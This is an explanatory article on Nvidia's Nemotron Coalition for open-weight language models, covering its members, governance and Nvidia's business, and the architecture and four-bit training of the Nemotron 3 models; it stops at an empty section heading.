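# Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition for open frontier models

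## Nvidia, open models and the Nemotron family before March 2026

The Nemotron Coalition is a group of AI companies that Nvidia, the American chip maker, formed in March 2026 to build an openly released language model. It began with eight members, including the French developer Mistral AI, the search company Perplexity and the coding tool maker Cursor. Four more joined in June. Their shared model is to serve as the base of Nemotron 4, the next generation of Nvidia's own model family. As of 1 December 2026, Nvidia had not released the first Nemotron 4 model, which it had announced for early 2027.

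### How developers make and release a model

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word, from the tokens so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The "8B" in Nemotron-3 8B, the first model Nvidia released under the Nemotron name, means that it has eight billion parameters.

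Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming but may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Nvidia's paper *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes two main parts of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and earns a reward for success.

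Nvidia published the Nemotron-3 8B base model together with several versions built from the same pretraining. It offered the base model to businesses that wanted to adapt it with their own data. One chat version was fine-tuned on examples, and a second added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made it better at conversation without further customization. A third let users adjust the characteristics of its answers while it was running, and a separate version answered questions using a company's own documents. Sharing a base model is useful because one developer pays for the expensive pretraining once, and others can then adapt the result for uses the first developer never considered.

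Inference is running a finished model to produce output. Training costs come before release, while inference costs recur with every answer. Training and inference need the same sort of chip. The final training run accounts for only part of the computing used to develop a model. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia and one of the leaders of Nemotron, said in a talk quoted by Turing Post that building the model itself usually takes less than a third of that computing. The rest goes into experiments, generating synthetic data (training text that other models write) and similar work.

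The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text in and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, post-train it further or build a product on it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers usually publish these files on Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post announcing Nvidia's agreement to buy the site for $12.93 billion, puts the number of models there at more than 3 million.

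Open models differ in their licences and in how much their developers release. Outsiders can use and adapt a model if they have only its weights, but to reproduce it they also need the training data and code. Few developers publish pretraining data, partly because doing so carries legal risk, as the researcher Nathan Lambert remarked to Catanzaro in *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, published in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

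### How Nvidia earns its money

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once. Training and inference consist mostly of such multiplications. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of revenue.

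That figure covers both the chips and the networks that join thousands of them into one machine. In the same quarter of 2025, computing brought in $43.0 billion of the $51.2 billion in data-center revenue and networking brought in $8.2 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the amount a year earlier, came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. These customers probably have the most use for open-weight models, since many of them run AI on their own machines and have no frontier model of their own.

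Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, was its chief executive when the coalition began. He resigned in November 2026, according to Nvidia, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive.

Nvidia courted AI researchers long before it released its own models. In the Interconnects interview, Catanzaro recalled first trying CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, as a Berkeley graduate student in 2006, after the company's chief scientist demonstrated it there. He said a small piece of machine-learning code took fifteen minutes to rewrite and then ran about two hundred times faster. He also credits this outreach with AlexNet, the academic image classifier that ran on Nvidia's chips and set off the deep-learning boom.

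Nvidia turned next to language models. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, appeared in 2017. As Catanzaro remembers it, some companies then claimed that nobody could build transformers on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia responded with Megatron, software that splits the training of one large model across many GPUs. The first public version came out in 2019, and AI start-ups still widely use Megatron.

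### Nemotron from 2023 to March 2026

The Nemotron models began as business software. When Nemotron-3 8B came out in November 2023, users had to accept Nvidia's general product agreement for AI, as Microsoft (2023) told its Azure cloud customers. The table follows Interconnects' timeline but adds the March 2026 release and omits some smaller models.

| Date | Release | Parameters | What was new |
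|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Nemotron-3 8B | 8 billion | First Nemotron, for business chatbots |
| February 2024 | Nemotron-4 15B | 15 billion | Many languages; 8 trillion tokens of pretraining |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | Permissive licence; published method for synthetic data |
| October 2024 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 70 billion | Nvidia's post-training on Meta's Llama |
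| March–June 2025 | Nemotron-H | up to 47 billion | First hybrid design for cheaper inference |
| May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron | 8, 49 and 253 billion | Reasoning models, again on Llama |
| September 2025 | Nemotron Nano 2 | 9 billion | Small hybrid reasoning model |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | about 30 billion | First of the Nemotron 3 family |
| March 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | Second of the family |

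Nemotron version numbers are easy to confuse because Nvidia has used 3 and 4 twice. Nemotron-3 8B and the two Nemotron-4 models are older models, unrelated to the Nemotron 3 family of December 2025 or to the Nemotron 4 that the coalition's model is to underpin.

Nemotron-4 340B was the first large open release. Nvidia presented it less as a chatbot than as a tool for generating training data. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) recommends using it to produce synthetic text for training smaller models, and reports that over 98% of the data in the model's own post-training was synthetic. For about a year afterwards, Nvidia built some of its best-known language models by modifying and post-training Llama, Meta's open-weight family. By Nvidia's account, the largest of these competed with DeepSeek-R1, the leading Chinese reasoning model of early 2025. These models depended on Meta's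 open releases, so Nvidia stood to lose if those releases stopped.

Catanzaro blames the slow start partly on Nvidia's own organisation. One group had a model and another had a dataset. They hardly acknowledged each other's work in their papers, and each wanted its own share of GPUs. Over roughly the year and a half before the January 2026 interview, the groups merged their work into a single project with about twenty areas, each under one leader. By then about 500 people were working on Nemotron more or less full-time, and about 2,000 were invited to its all-hands meeting. In 2025 the project also began to publish large amounts of pretraining data. Lambert, whose own institute builds open models, considered this a real service to research.

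The merged effort produced Nemotron 3, which Nvidia (2025) announced on 15 December 2025 in three sizes: Nano with 30 billion parameters, Super with roughly 100 billion and Ultra with about 500 billion. All three are mixtures of experts, which means that each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks and uses about a tenth of the parameters. Nvidia released Nano the same day, along with three trillion tokens of new training data, and planned to release the larger two in the first half of 2026. In the white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release the weights, the training software, the recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. Lambert, who tracks downloads, told Catanzaro that Nano was on course to become one of the ten most downloaded models of all time, apparently among models of about its size.

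Super followed on 11 March 2026, five days before the coalition. It had grown slightly since December, to 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it the first open-weight leader from the United States since Meta's Llama 4, but its lead was in speed within its size class. It did less well on general ability. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put Super narrowly ahead of OpenAI's open-weight model and about level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small closed model from Anthropic. It trailed Qwen3.5 122B A10B, a Chinese open-weight model of almost exactly the same size. The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026) quotes Huang telling the audience at Nvidia's conference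 the following week, "We are at the frontier on every single one", in reference to the company's whole range of open models. The Artificial Analysis scores suggest that this was a generous description of its language models.

### The open-model field in early 2026

Meta was the main Western source of open weights for most of the preceding years, but its supply was dwindling by the winter of 2025–26. Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 open models to enable multi-agent systems* (2025) noted in December that Llama had gone without an update while Meta rebuilt its AI unit, and that the company might be turning to closed models. The Decoder reported that by March Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signalled that future models might not be fully open. Lambert, who had admired Zuckerberg's case for open models, said in January that the vision had "kind of faded".

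OpenAI had become somewhat more open by releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models considerably weaker than the ones it sold as a service. Lambert found that their downloads were on track to beat Llama's records, despite a cool initial reception and very little promotion. Anthropic released no open weights.

Chinese developers supplied most of the other open-weight models, including most of the best ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek shook stock markets with R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model that made investors doubt both the lead of the American laboratories and the amount of hardware anyone would need. Lambert writes in *Interconnects* that R1's success greatly sped up other companies' interest in open releases as a way to gain influence, though very few had a clear way to make money from them. By March 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi)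 and MiniMax were giving away nearly all their weights. When Nvidia finally released Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* still listed only Chinese models (Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2) as the most capable recent open-weight models for building agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

Open models still made up only about 20% of all use, although they cost 87% less on average to run in production, according to figures from MIT researchers in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026). The size of that gap suggests that something other than price limited their use. The Decoder found that Western industry had not widely adopted the Chinese models, and that newer tests often showed them further behind the best Western models than older, more familiar tests did. A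 Western company that wanted a strong open-weight model from a Western developer, with some assurance of a successor, therefore had few options. In January, Catanzaro said that closed AI was doing pretty well and that the open side could use more energy.

### The announcement of 16 March 2026

Nvidia presented the coalition on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. Nvidia (2026) said the aim was to advance "frontier open models through shared research, expertise, data and compute", so that companies and countries could adapt a common base to their own industries, regions and languages instead of each starting from scratch. For the first project, Mistral AI and Nvidia would develop a base model together and train it on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing service. The other members would contribute data, tests and expertise for the post-training. Kari Briski, who runs Nvidia's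 generative AI software, told SiliconANGLE that the practical reason for collaborating was that a frontier model takes more time, skill and computing than most organisations can pay for alone.

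## The members, what they commit to and who decides

Four of the eight founders mainly train language models: Mistral AI, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab and the Indian company Sarvam. Black Forest Labs, a German company, makes models that generate images and video. Cursor sells a code editor with an AI assistant, Perplexity answers questions by searching the web, and LangChain maintains software that developers use to build agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed Cursor and Sarvam under less familiar company names, AnySphere and Axonwise, so its list can appear to name different founders.

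On 4 June 2026, during its conference in Taipei, Nvidia announced four more members: H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. According to H Company's *Nemotron Coalition* (2026), the company started in Paris in 2023 and works on computer use, meaning AI that carries out tasks in ordinary software and web pages. NAVER Cloud belongs to Naver, the South Korean search company. Nous Research is an American developer of open models and agents. Prime Intellect (2026) says its public hub has more than 2,500 reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scores) from over 400 contributors.

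The membership after June is less certain. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia said the coalition had "expanded with new cybersecurity partners". A Chinese news report, IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), names them as ReversingLabs and Veracode, which both check software for security problems. ReversingLabs (2025) had earlier found malware in two models on Hugging Face. 杨 (2026), in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*, gives the same names in almost the same words, so the two reports probably share a source and should count as one.

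IT之家 also lists Databricks and CrowdStrike among the coalition's partners, without calling them new. Neither was among the twelve members Nvidia named in March and June. They presumably joined between June and December, unless IT之家 uses "partner" more loosely than Nvidia uses "member". The table therefore lists those twelve members and four companies whose membership is a little less certain.

| Company | Country | Business | Joined | Its own models |
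|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Image and video models | March 2026 | Some open, some closed |
| Cursor | United States | AI code editor | March 2026 | Closed |
| LangChain | United States | Software for building agents | March 2026 | Makes open-source software, not models |
| Mistral AI | France | Language models | March 2026 | Many open, some closed |
| Perplexity | United States | AI search | March 2026 | Mostly closed |
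| Reflection AI | United States | Language models | March 2026 | Open models are its stated aim |
| Sarvam | India | Models for Indian languages | March 2026 | Some open |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Models and a training service | March 2026 | Open releases include Inkling 2 Mini |
| H Company | France | Computer-use agents | June 2026 | Some open |
| NAVER Cloud | South Korea | Cloud services and Korean models | June 2026 | Some open |
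| Nous Research | United States | Language models and agents | June 2026 | Open |
| Prime Intellect | United States | Training environments and services | June 2026 | Open |
| Databricks | United States | Data and AI platform | By December 2026 | Some open |
| CrowdStrike | United States | Cybersecurity | By December 2026 | Builds on Nemotron |
| ReversingLabs | United States | File and software security | Reported December 2026 | Not a model developer |
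| Veracode | United States | Software security testing | Reported December 2026 | Not a model developer |

Nvidia has described the coalition's scope in different ways. Its running account of the March conference, NVIDIA (2026), describes the coalition as bringing partners together around six families of models, with Nemotron as the language family. The founding announcement is narrower and names only one specific project, the base model with Mistral AI. Robotics models have a separate group, the Cosmos Coalition.

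### What a member promises

A company can join without promising much in public. In its founding announcement, Nvidia says members "may contribute" expertise, including data, evaluation frameworks, research and experts. It refers to individual companies' "expected contributions" and says the partners will continue to develop their own models and platforms.

The chief executives who spoke in the same announcement went further, but some were more specific than others, and none gave a quantity or a date. Arthur Mensch said that Mistral AI would "take a leading role in training" the models. Cursor promised performance requirements and test data. LangChain promised to evaluate the models and provide a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. Perplexity offered its expertise in model development. Sarvam said it would "contribute our support", and Mira Murati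 said Thinking Machines Lab was "keen to support" the coalition's mission, without specifying how. Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs praised open models and coalitions "between independent partners" but named no contribution.

Prime Intellect came closest to making a promise that outsiders could check. It said it would publish everything it contributes under two permissive licences, at the same time as the Nemotron releases that include those contributions. It also invited other builders of training environments to add theirs through its public hub, so some of the material that reaches Nemotron may come from people outside the member companies. H Company's statement was the furthest from such a promise. Its chief executive, Gautier Cloix, said that working with the other members would speed up H Company's own work on open models, but did not say what they would get from H Company.

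These loose terms make sense because several members compete with one another, and some compete with Nvidia's own models. A start-up in that position would have been foolish to sign over its best data. Cursor can safely share the test data it offered, which shows Nvidia what a coding model should be able to do but reveals less than a record of how programmers actually work. If Nvidia trains towards those tests, Cursor also gets a base model that suits its product better.

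Membership is a poor guide to who did the work. A company that sent a team of researchers is listed the same way as one that only supplied a supportive quotation. The public terms also give Nvidia no way to compel members to contribute, so it can't safely plan a training schedule around their contributions.

### Who decides

The founding announcement contains no charter, voting rules, budget or exclusivity terms. The statements that H Company and Prime Intellect published on joining don't mention a vote, a fee or a committee seat. Press releases don't usually include such details, and Nvidia and Mistral AI may well have a contract for the model they are developing together, which companies usually keep private. But under the published terms, Nvidia has nearly all the control.

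Nvidia's control is clearest over release dates. At the end of the founding announcement, Nvidia states that the development, release and timing of its products' features remain "at the sole discretion of NVIDIA", and that it accepts no liability for delay or failure to deliver. This is routine legal wording for a product announcement and doesn't suggest that Nvidia is having doubts, but it means that neither the members nor the public can hold Nvidia to "early 2027" for Nemotron 4. The wording covers "our products", which plainly includes the Nemotron 4 family. It is less clear whether it also covers a base model that Mistral AI co-developed, and the announcement doesn't say who will own the weights.

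Nvidia also owns the Nemotron trademark. Members who disliked the project's direction could probably build on the published weights, depending on the licence, but they would have to give the result another name. The shared model trains on computers that Nvidia supplies through DGX Cloud, so Nvidia is in a strong position to decide when a training run starts, how large it is and when it stops.

Meta took a different approach with PyTorch, the software it created that most AI researchers use to build and train models. In 2022 it handed PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's governing board included several of Meta's competitors, as well as Nvidia. This gives PyTorch users some assurance that the project won't end if one company changes its mind, and the Nemotron announcement offers no comparable assurance.

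The members have some leverage because they can withhold their contributions, leave, or put their effort into their own models. Mistral AI has the most because it is helping to build the base model, while the others mainly supply post-training material that Nvidia could replace with some effort. Nvidia also can't recall weights it has published, but that gives members no control over the next model. Companies that build on Nemotron therefore depend on Nvidia's later decisions, a risk Nvidia once took with Meta's Llama.

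Catanzaro blamed Nemotron's slow start on rivalry between groups inside Nvidia, and giving sixteen companies equal votes might well have recreated that problem on a larger scale. This is an argument for leaving one company in charge, but a charter could have left the technical decisions with Nvidia and still committed it to a licence, a minimum period of support or some notice before it stopped.

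### Members as customers and competitors

Many members already build on Nemotron, which gives them a reason to contribute even without a contract. According to Nvidia, Perplexity uses Nemotron 3 Ultra in its search engine and in an agent product. Nvidia released Ultra, a large model, on the day the four June members joined. NAVER Cloud received early access to it. Three days before announcing NAVER Cloud as a member, Nvidia reported that the company was training its next model, HyperClova-X Next, with Ultra's architecture and Nvidia's datasets. Sarvam was building multilingual voice agents for public services and finance in India. Prime Intellect sells a hosted service that lets customers adapt Nemotron models to their own work.

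CrowdStrike fits the same pattern. In September 2026 it presented SafeMind, a system of security agents that Nvidia says it built with Nemotron models. Better cybersecurity data in Nemotron 4 would therefore improve CrowdStrike's own product. This is probably a stronger tie than anything in the founding announcement, and it should last as long as Nemotron is a good choice. But such a tie could easily weaken. Perplexity's router sends each task to a fine-tuned open model or a proprietary one, whichever suits the task, so Perplexity could move work away from Nemotron without leaving the coalition or announcing a change.

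Members also compete with Nemotron directly. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog from 1 December, presents new open models for agents, including Nemotron 4 Super, the first of the Nemotron 4 family, and Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines Lab. A developer choosing a model for an agent might consider either. The founding terms allow this competition, and Nvidia evidently doesn't mind it, since it advertised both models in a post about the Nvidia computers that run them. But a laboratory has a limited number of researchers, and a member with its own open models to finish will probably put those first.

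### Who is missing

The sixteen companies do not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The first three earn their money in AI largely from closed models, and any data or expertise they gave Nemotron would help a free competitor. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that they also stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that Nvidia launched in July 2026 to build open security tools for agents. The two groups are easy to confuse, but membership in one does not imply membership in the other.

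Meta's absence is more interesting, because by December it was offering a large open model again, Muse Spark Open. Nvidia helped to publicise it through Delgado's post, which promotes it as a frontier-class model that users can run at home or in the office on eight of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers linked together. The main reason Briski gave for working together was cost, and a company of Meta's size can pay for its own pretraining.

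Chinese developers, who made most of the best open-weight models in early 2026, are also missing. Neither side has said much about why, but American export controls and the political mood would make a joint training project with DeepSeek or Alibaba very hard to arrange. The coalition therefore has to reach the frontier without the leading closed-model companies or most of the leading open-model ones.

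Nvidia's account of whom the project serves has shifted somewhat. In the March announcement, Huang said the coalition would help ensure that AI is "shaped with the world and built for the world", and the founders included French, German and Indian companies. Cloix said similarly in June that French and European companies needed to take part in such international projects. The December announcement, made in Washington, opens with American technology leadership, and IT之家 reports Briski saying that open models are vital to it. All four companies first named after June are American. This American emphasis may reflect the audience in Washington more than any change of plan, but it is awkward for members such as Sarvam and NAVER Cloud, whose customers want AI that doesn't depend on a foreign power.

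### Huang's resignation

Because Nvidia controls so much, it matters who runs the company. Huang had been the coalition's most prominent advocate. He announced it on stage in March, and in September he presented SafeMind with CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz. SiliconANGLE reported his resignation on 12 November 2026. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the resignation as abrupt.

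Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts on a call on 17 November that it was "business as usual at Nvidia". Harvey Jones, who chairs the board, said on the call that the board had no intention of bringing Huang back. Kress also raised the company's forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Nemotron is therefore unlikely to run short of money under a new chief executive, though it might face other threats.

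The programme continued after the resignation. On 1 December, less than three weeks after the news broke, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027 and credited the coalition with data and expertise for it. Briski, who had explained the coalition to reporters in March, was still speaking for Nvidia's open models. This is decent evidence that nobody at Nvidia rushed to cancel the project, but weaker evidence about the longer term, because a company prepares an announcement of this size well in advance and most of the decisions behind it probably date from Huang's time. A permanent successor could reduce spending on open models or change the terms of release, and nothing in the coalition's published terms would prevent that.

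## The Nemotron 3 models and how they are fitted to Nvidia's chips

The coalition inherited a largely finished design, which Nvidia explains in detail in its technical reports on Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra. Most of the models' unusual features are meant to get more tokens per second from a given set of chips without losing much accuracy.

The figures below come from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's Super report and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nano has the same basic layers as Super and Ultra but lacks LatentMoE and multi-token prediction. Nvidia trained it in an ordinary 16-bit number format.

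| | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 31.6 billion | 120 billion | 550 billion |
| Active for each token | 3.2 billion | 12 billion | 55 billion |
| Layers | 52 | 88 | 108 |
| Numbers that represent one token | 2,688 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Experts in each expert layer | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Experts the router picks per token | 6 | 22 | 22 |
| Pretraining tokens | 25 trillion | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |
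| Main number format in pretraining | 16-bit | NVFP4 | NVFP4 |

### One token's path through the model

The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer then computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. Attention layers and Mamba-2 layers bring in information from earlier in the text, while expert layers process each token by itself. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

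Ordinary transformers use attention. For each token, an attention layer computes keys, which work like labels, and values, which hold content, and stores both in a cache. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with every stored key and adds up the values, giving the most weight to the best matches. This lets the model retrieve a name from hundreds of pages earlier, but the cache and the work per token both grow with the length of the text. In Nemotron 3, each attention layer stores two keys and two values per token, each 128 numbers long, for a total of 512 numbers. At one byte per number, a million tokens take up 512 megabytes in each attention layer, and each user's text needs its own cache.

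A Mamba-2 layer keeps a summary of fixed size instead. The summary is a grid of numbers, S. For each token the layer computes three vectors (k, v and q) and a decay factor, α, and then updates the grid:

S(new) = α × S(old) + kᵀv

The decay factor weakens older content, and the product kᵀv writes the new token into the grid. The layer then multiplies q by the new grid to retrieve what is relevant to the current token. In Ultra, one Mamba-2 layer's summary contains about 2.1 million numbers, or 4.2 megabytes at 16 bits, however long the text is. An attention layer needs that much space for about 8,000 tokens, so Mamba-2 saves memory only on texts longer than that, which agents and reasoning models routinely produce.

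A summary of fixed size loses detail, which is why Nvidia keeps a few attention layers. The cache sizes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* imply that the model has 12 of them, along with 48 Mamba-2 layers and 48 expert layers. At a million tokens, the 12 attention layers need about 6 gigabytes of memory per user. If the 48 Mamba-2 layers used attention too, the total would be about 31 gigabytes.

Mamba-2 also makes it easier to extend a model to long texts. It processes tokens in order, so Nemotron 3 doesn't need the separate position markers that often fail beyond the lengths a model has trained on. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs, Nano's base model still fell from 74.5 at 128,000 tokens to 54.2 at a million. Ultra scored 94.7 at a million tokens after post-training.

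The expert layers hold most of the parameters. In Super and Ultra, a small router scores 512 experts for each token, sends the token to the 22 with the highest scores and combines their results. A shared expert also processes every token. Using only a few experts at a time reduces arithmetic but not storage, because the chips must hold every expert in case the next token needs it.

### LatentMoE

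The number of users determines what slows expert layers down most. With few users, a chip spends most of its time reading expert weights from memory. With many, the server spreads the experts over several chips, and sending the tokens' vectors between them becomes the bottleneck. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* points out that shorter vectors reduce both the memory reads and the communication between chips.

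LatentMoE shortens the vector before it reaches the experts. In Super, a matrix compresses it from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, the experts work on the compressed version, and a second matrix expands their combined result to full length. This makes each expert's weight matrices and each message between chips a quarter of the size. Nvidia uses the saving to add more experts, which improves accuracy while the model needs about the same resources to run.

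To test LatentMoE, Nvidia trained two models with the same settings on a trillion tokens. Each had about 73 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active. One had 128 standard experts per layer and used 6 per token, and the other had 512 compressed experts and used 22. LatentMoE raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 48.3% to 52.9%, and the average on programming tests from 52.0% to 55.1%. Scores on common-sense questions barely changed. The comparison is fairly clean because the models were almost exactly the same size, but it covers only that size. According to Nvidia's report on Super, quality collapses when the vector becomes too short for the task, which limits how far developers can compress it.

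### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally needs a full pass through its layers for every token it writes. When it serves only a few users, it spends most of that time reading its weights from memory, so checking several tokens takes hardly longer than producing one. Multi-token prediction uses this by adding a small module that drafts the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. The main model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own. With the standard checking method, the text follows the same probabilities as it would without drafting, so generation is faster without reducing quality.

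With drafts of seven tokens, Super produced an average of 3.45 tokens per pass. It did best on multilingual text (4.05) and worst on role-play (2.82), presumably because invented dialogue is harder to predict. In a test of Ultra with a single user, drafts of six tokens made generation 2.89 times as fast, and longer drafts gave a smaller speedup. The benefit shrinks when many users share the chips, because the chips are already busy and rejected drafts waste processing capacity. Operators can therefore change the draft length or turn drafting off.

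Multi-token prediction also helps in training. In a test on a model with 8 billion active parameters, learning to predict several tokens ahead raised benchmark scores by about 2.4% on average. During Ultra's reinforcement learning, the model writes long attempts at each task, and drafting made it 1.46 times as fast at writing them.

Mamba-2 makes drafting harder. If the model rejects a drafted token, an attention layer can delete its cache entry, but a Mamba-2 layer has already blended the token into its summary. In Ultra, the serving software saves a copy of the summary at every draft step, which takes memory and time. Nvidia developed a more efficient method for Nemotron 3.5, and a university group independently had the same idea. The software saves the summary only occasionally and recomputes the latest steps from a short list of recent inputs. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*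 (2026), this increased output by about 5 to 6%.

### NVFP4 and the memory it saves

Developers usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. NVFP4 uses four bits, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Each block of 16 weights shares an eight-bit scale so that these values can fit weights of very different sizes. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, a scale of 0.02 maps it to 6, the largest available value. A weight of 0.045 in the same block becomes 2.25, which rounds to 2, and the chip later reads it as 0.04. A further 32-bit scale covers the whole matrix and adds almost nothing to its size.

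Each weight therefore takes 4 bits plus a sixteenth of the 8-bit scale, or 4.5 bits. For Ultra:

550 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 = about 309 gigabytes

At 16 bits the same model needs 1,100 gigabytes. The version of Ultra that Nvidia released averages 5.03 bits and needs about 354 gigabytes. Its routed experts use NVFP4, while the other parts keep 8 or 16 bits. Nvidia chose this mix after trying averages from 4.85 to 7.19 bits. Going from 4.85 to 5.03 raised the score on a test of reasoning over long documents from 62.3 to 64.7. Above 5.03, Nvidia could not distinguish the effect of extra bits from noise.

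Training in four bits is harder than storing a finished model in four bits, because training consists of many small corrections that a coarse format can easily lose. Nvidia rounds the corrections at random, with probabilities that depend on distance, so 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. Over many steps the rounding errors largely cancel out. A mixing step also spreads unusually large values over their neighbours, so that one outlier doesn't ruin the scale for its whole block. Some parts of the model stay out of NVFP4 altogether during training:

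| Part of the model | Format | Nvidia's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of the network | BF16 | Keeps training stable |
| Matrices in the attention layers | BF16 | The model has few attention layers and needs them to be accurate |
| Mamba-2 output matrix | MXFP8 (8-bit) | NVFP4 turned up to 40% of values into zero on Nano |
| LatentMoE compression and expansion | BF16 | They take so little time that NVFP4 would save almost nothing |
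| Multi-token module | BF16 | Preserves the quality of the drafts |

Researchers usually measure how lower precision affects accuracy by comparing the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In a test on Nano's design, the loss was less than 1% higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit training. On a larger model with 8 billion active parameters, the gap was under 0.6%, and the NVFP4 and 16-bit versions did about equally well on benchmarks.

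The evidence for Ultra is less direct, since a second full training run in 16 bits would have been very expensive. Nvidia instead took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to 16 bits and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The gap between the two formats stayed below 0.4% on average, but on the first two copies it was still growing at the end, from about 0.27% to 0.34%, so a complete 16-bit run might have shown a larger gap. On the third copy the gap almost vanished, but this is weak evidence in NVFP4's favour because training was going wrong in both formats by then.

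Four-bit training had a side effect in Super as well. By the end of pretraining, the corrections for about 7% of its parameters were exactly zero, so the training data no longer changed those weights. In a comparison on Nano, NVFP4 produced roughly three times as many zeros as 16-bit training, and switching back to 16 bits reduced the number. Super may therefore have lost a little capacity, though there is no obvious sign of this in its benchmark scores.

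### How Nvidia trained Super and Ultra

Nvidia pretrained Super on 20 trillion tokens of varied text, then on 5 trillion of higher quality. For Ultra, it used 15 trillion tokens of varied text, then 5 trillion of higher quality. Nvidia had planned a longer run for Ultra, but training broke down twice.

Training first broke down at about 8 trillion tokens, when the loss started to climb. To reduce traffic between chips, Nvidia had begun adding up some corrections in 16 bits rather than 32. The multi-token module's corrections to the output layer are small, and the shorter format effectively rounded them away. Training recovered after Nvidia returned to an earlier copy of the model and restored the 32-bit sums.

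Nvidia never found the cause of Ultra's second breakdown, at about 16 trillion tokens. It went back to 15 trillion, began shrinking the size of each training step earlier than planned, and ended the run at 20 trillion. Switching to 16 bits did not stop the breakdown, so NVFP4 is probably not the direct cause, though it could have done some damage earlier. One warning sign came at around 11 trillion tokens, when the vectors in the early layers showed large spikes in size, which had not happened with Nano or Super. By 12 trillion, the busiest expert in the first expert layer was also handling about twelve times the average load. Because the problem was never solved, a large Nemotron 4 model with the same design could break down in the same way.

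Ultra's post-training began with worked examples and reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. Nvidia also trained more than ten specialised models as teachers in areas such as programming, web search and conversation. In the final stage, Ultra attempted tasks and the teachers rated its attempts token by token. This worked well for agent tasks, raising the score on BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, from 31.0 to 44.4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the score rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, although the teacher had scored 32.1. According to Nvidia, this is because a teacher can only rate what the student tries, and Ultra rarely tried the lines of reasoning that the hardest questions needed.

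Many of the worked examples came from other developers' open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the science and mathematics solutions for the reasoning teacher, and MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1 supplied difficult web searches. Ultra therefore learned partly from competing Chinese models. Most coalition members are supposed to contribute to post-training, and their data could reduce this dependence.

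### Speed and accuracy in tests

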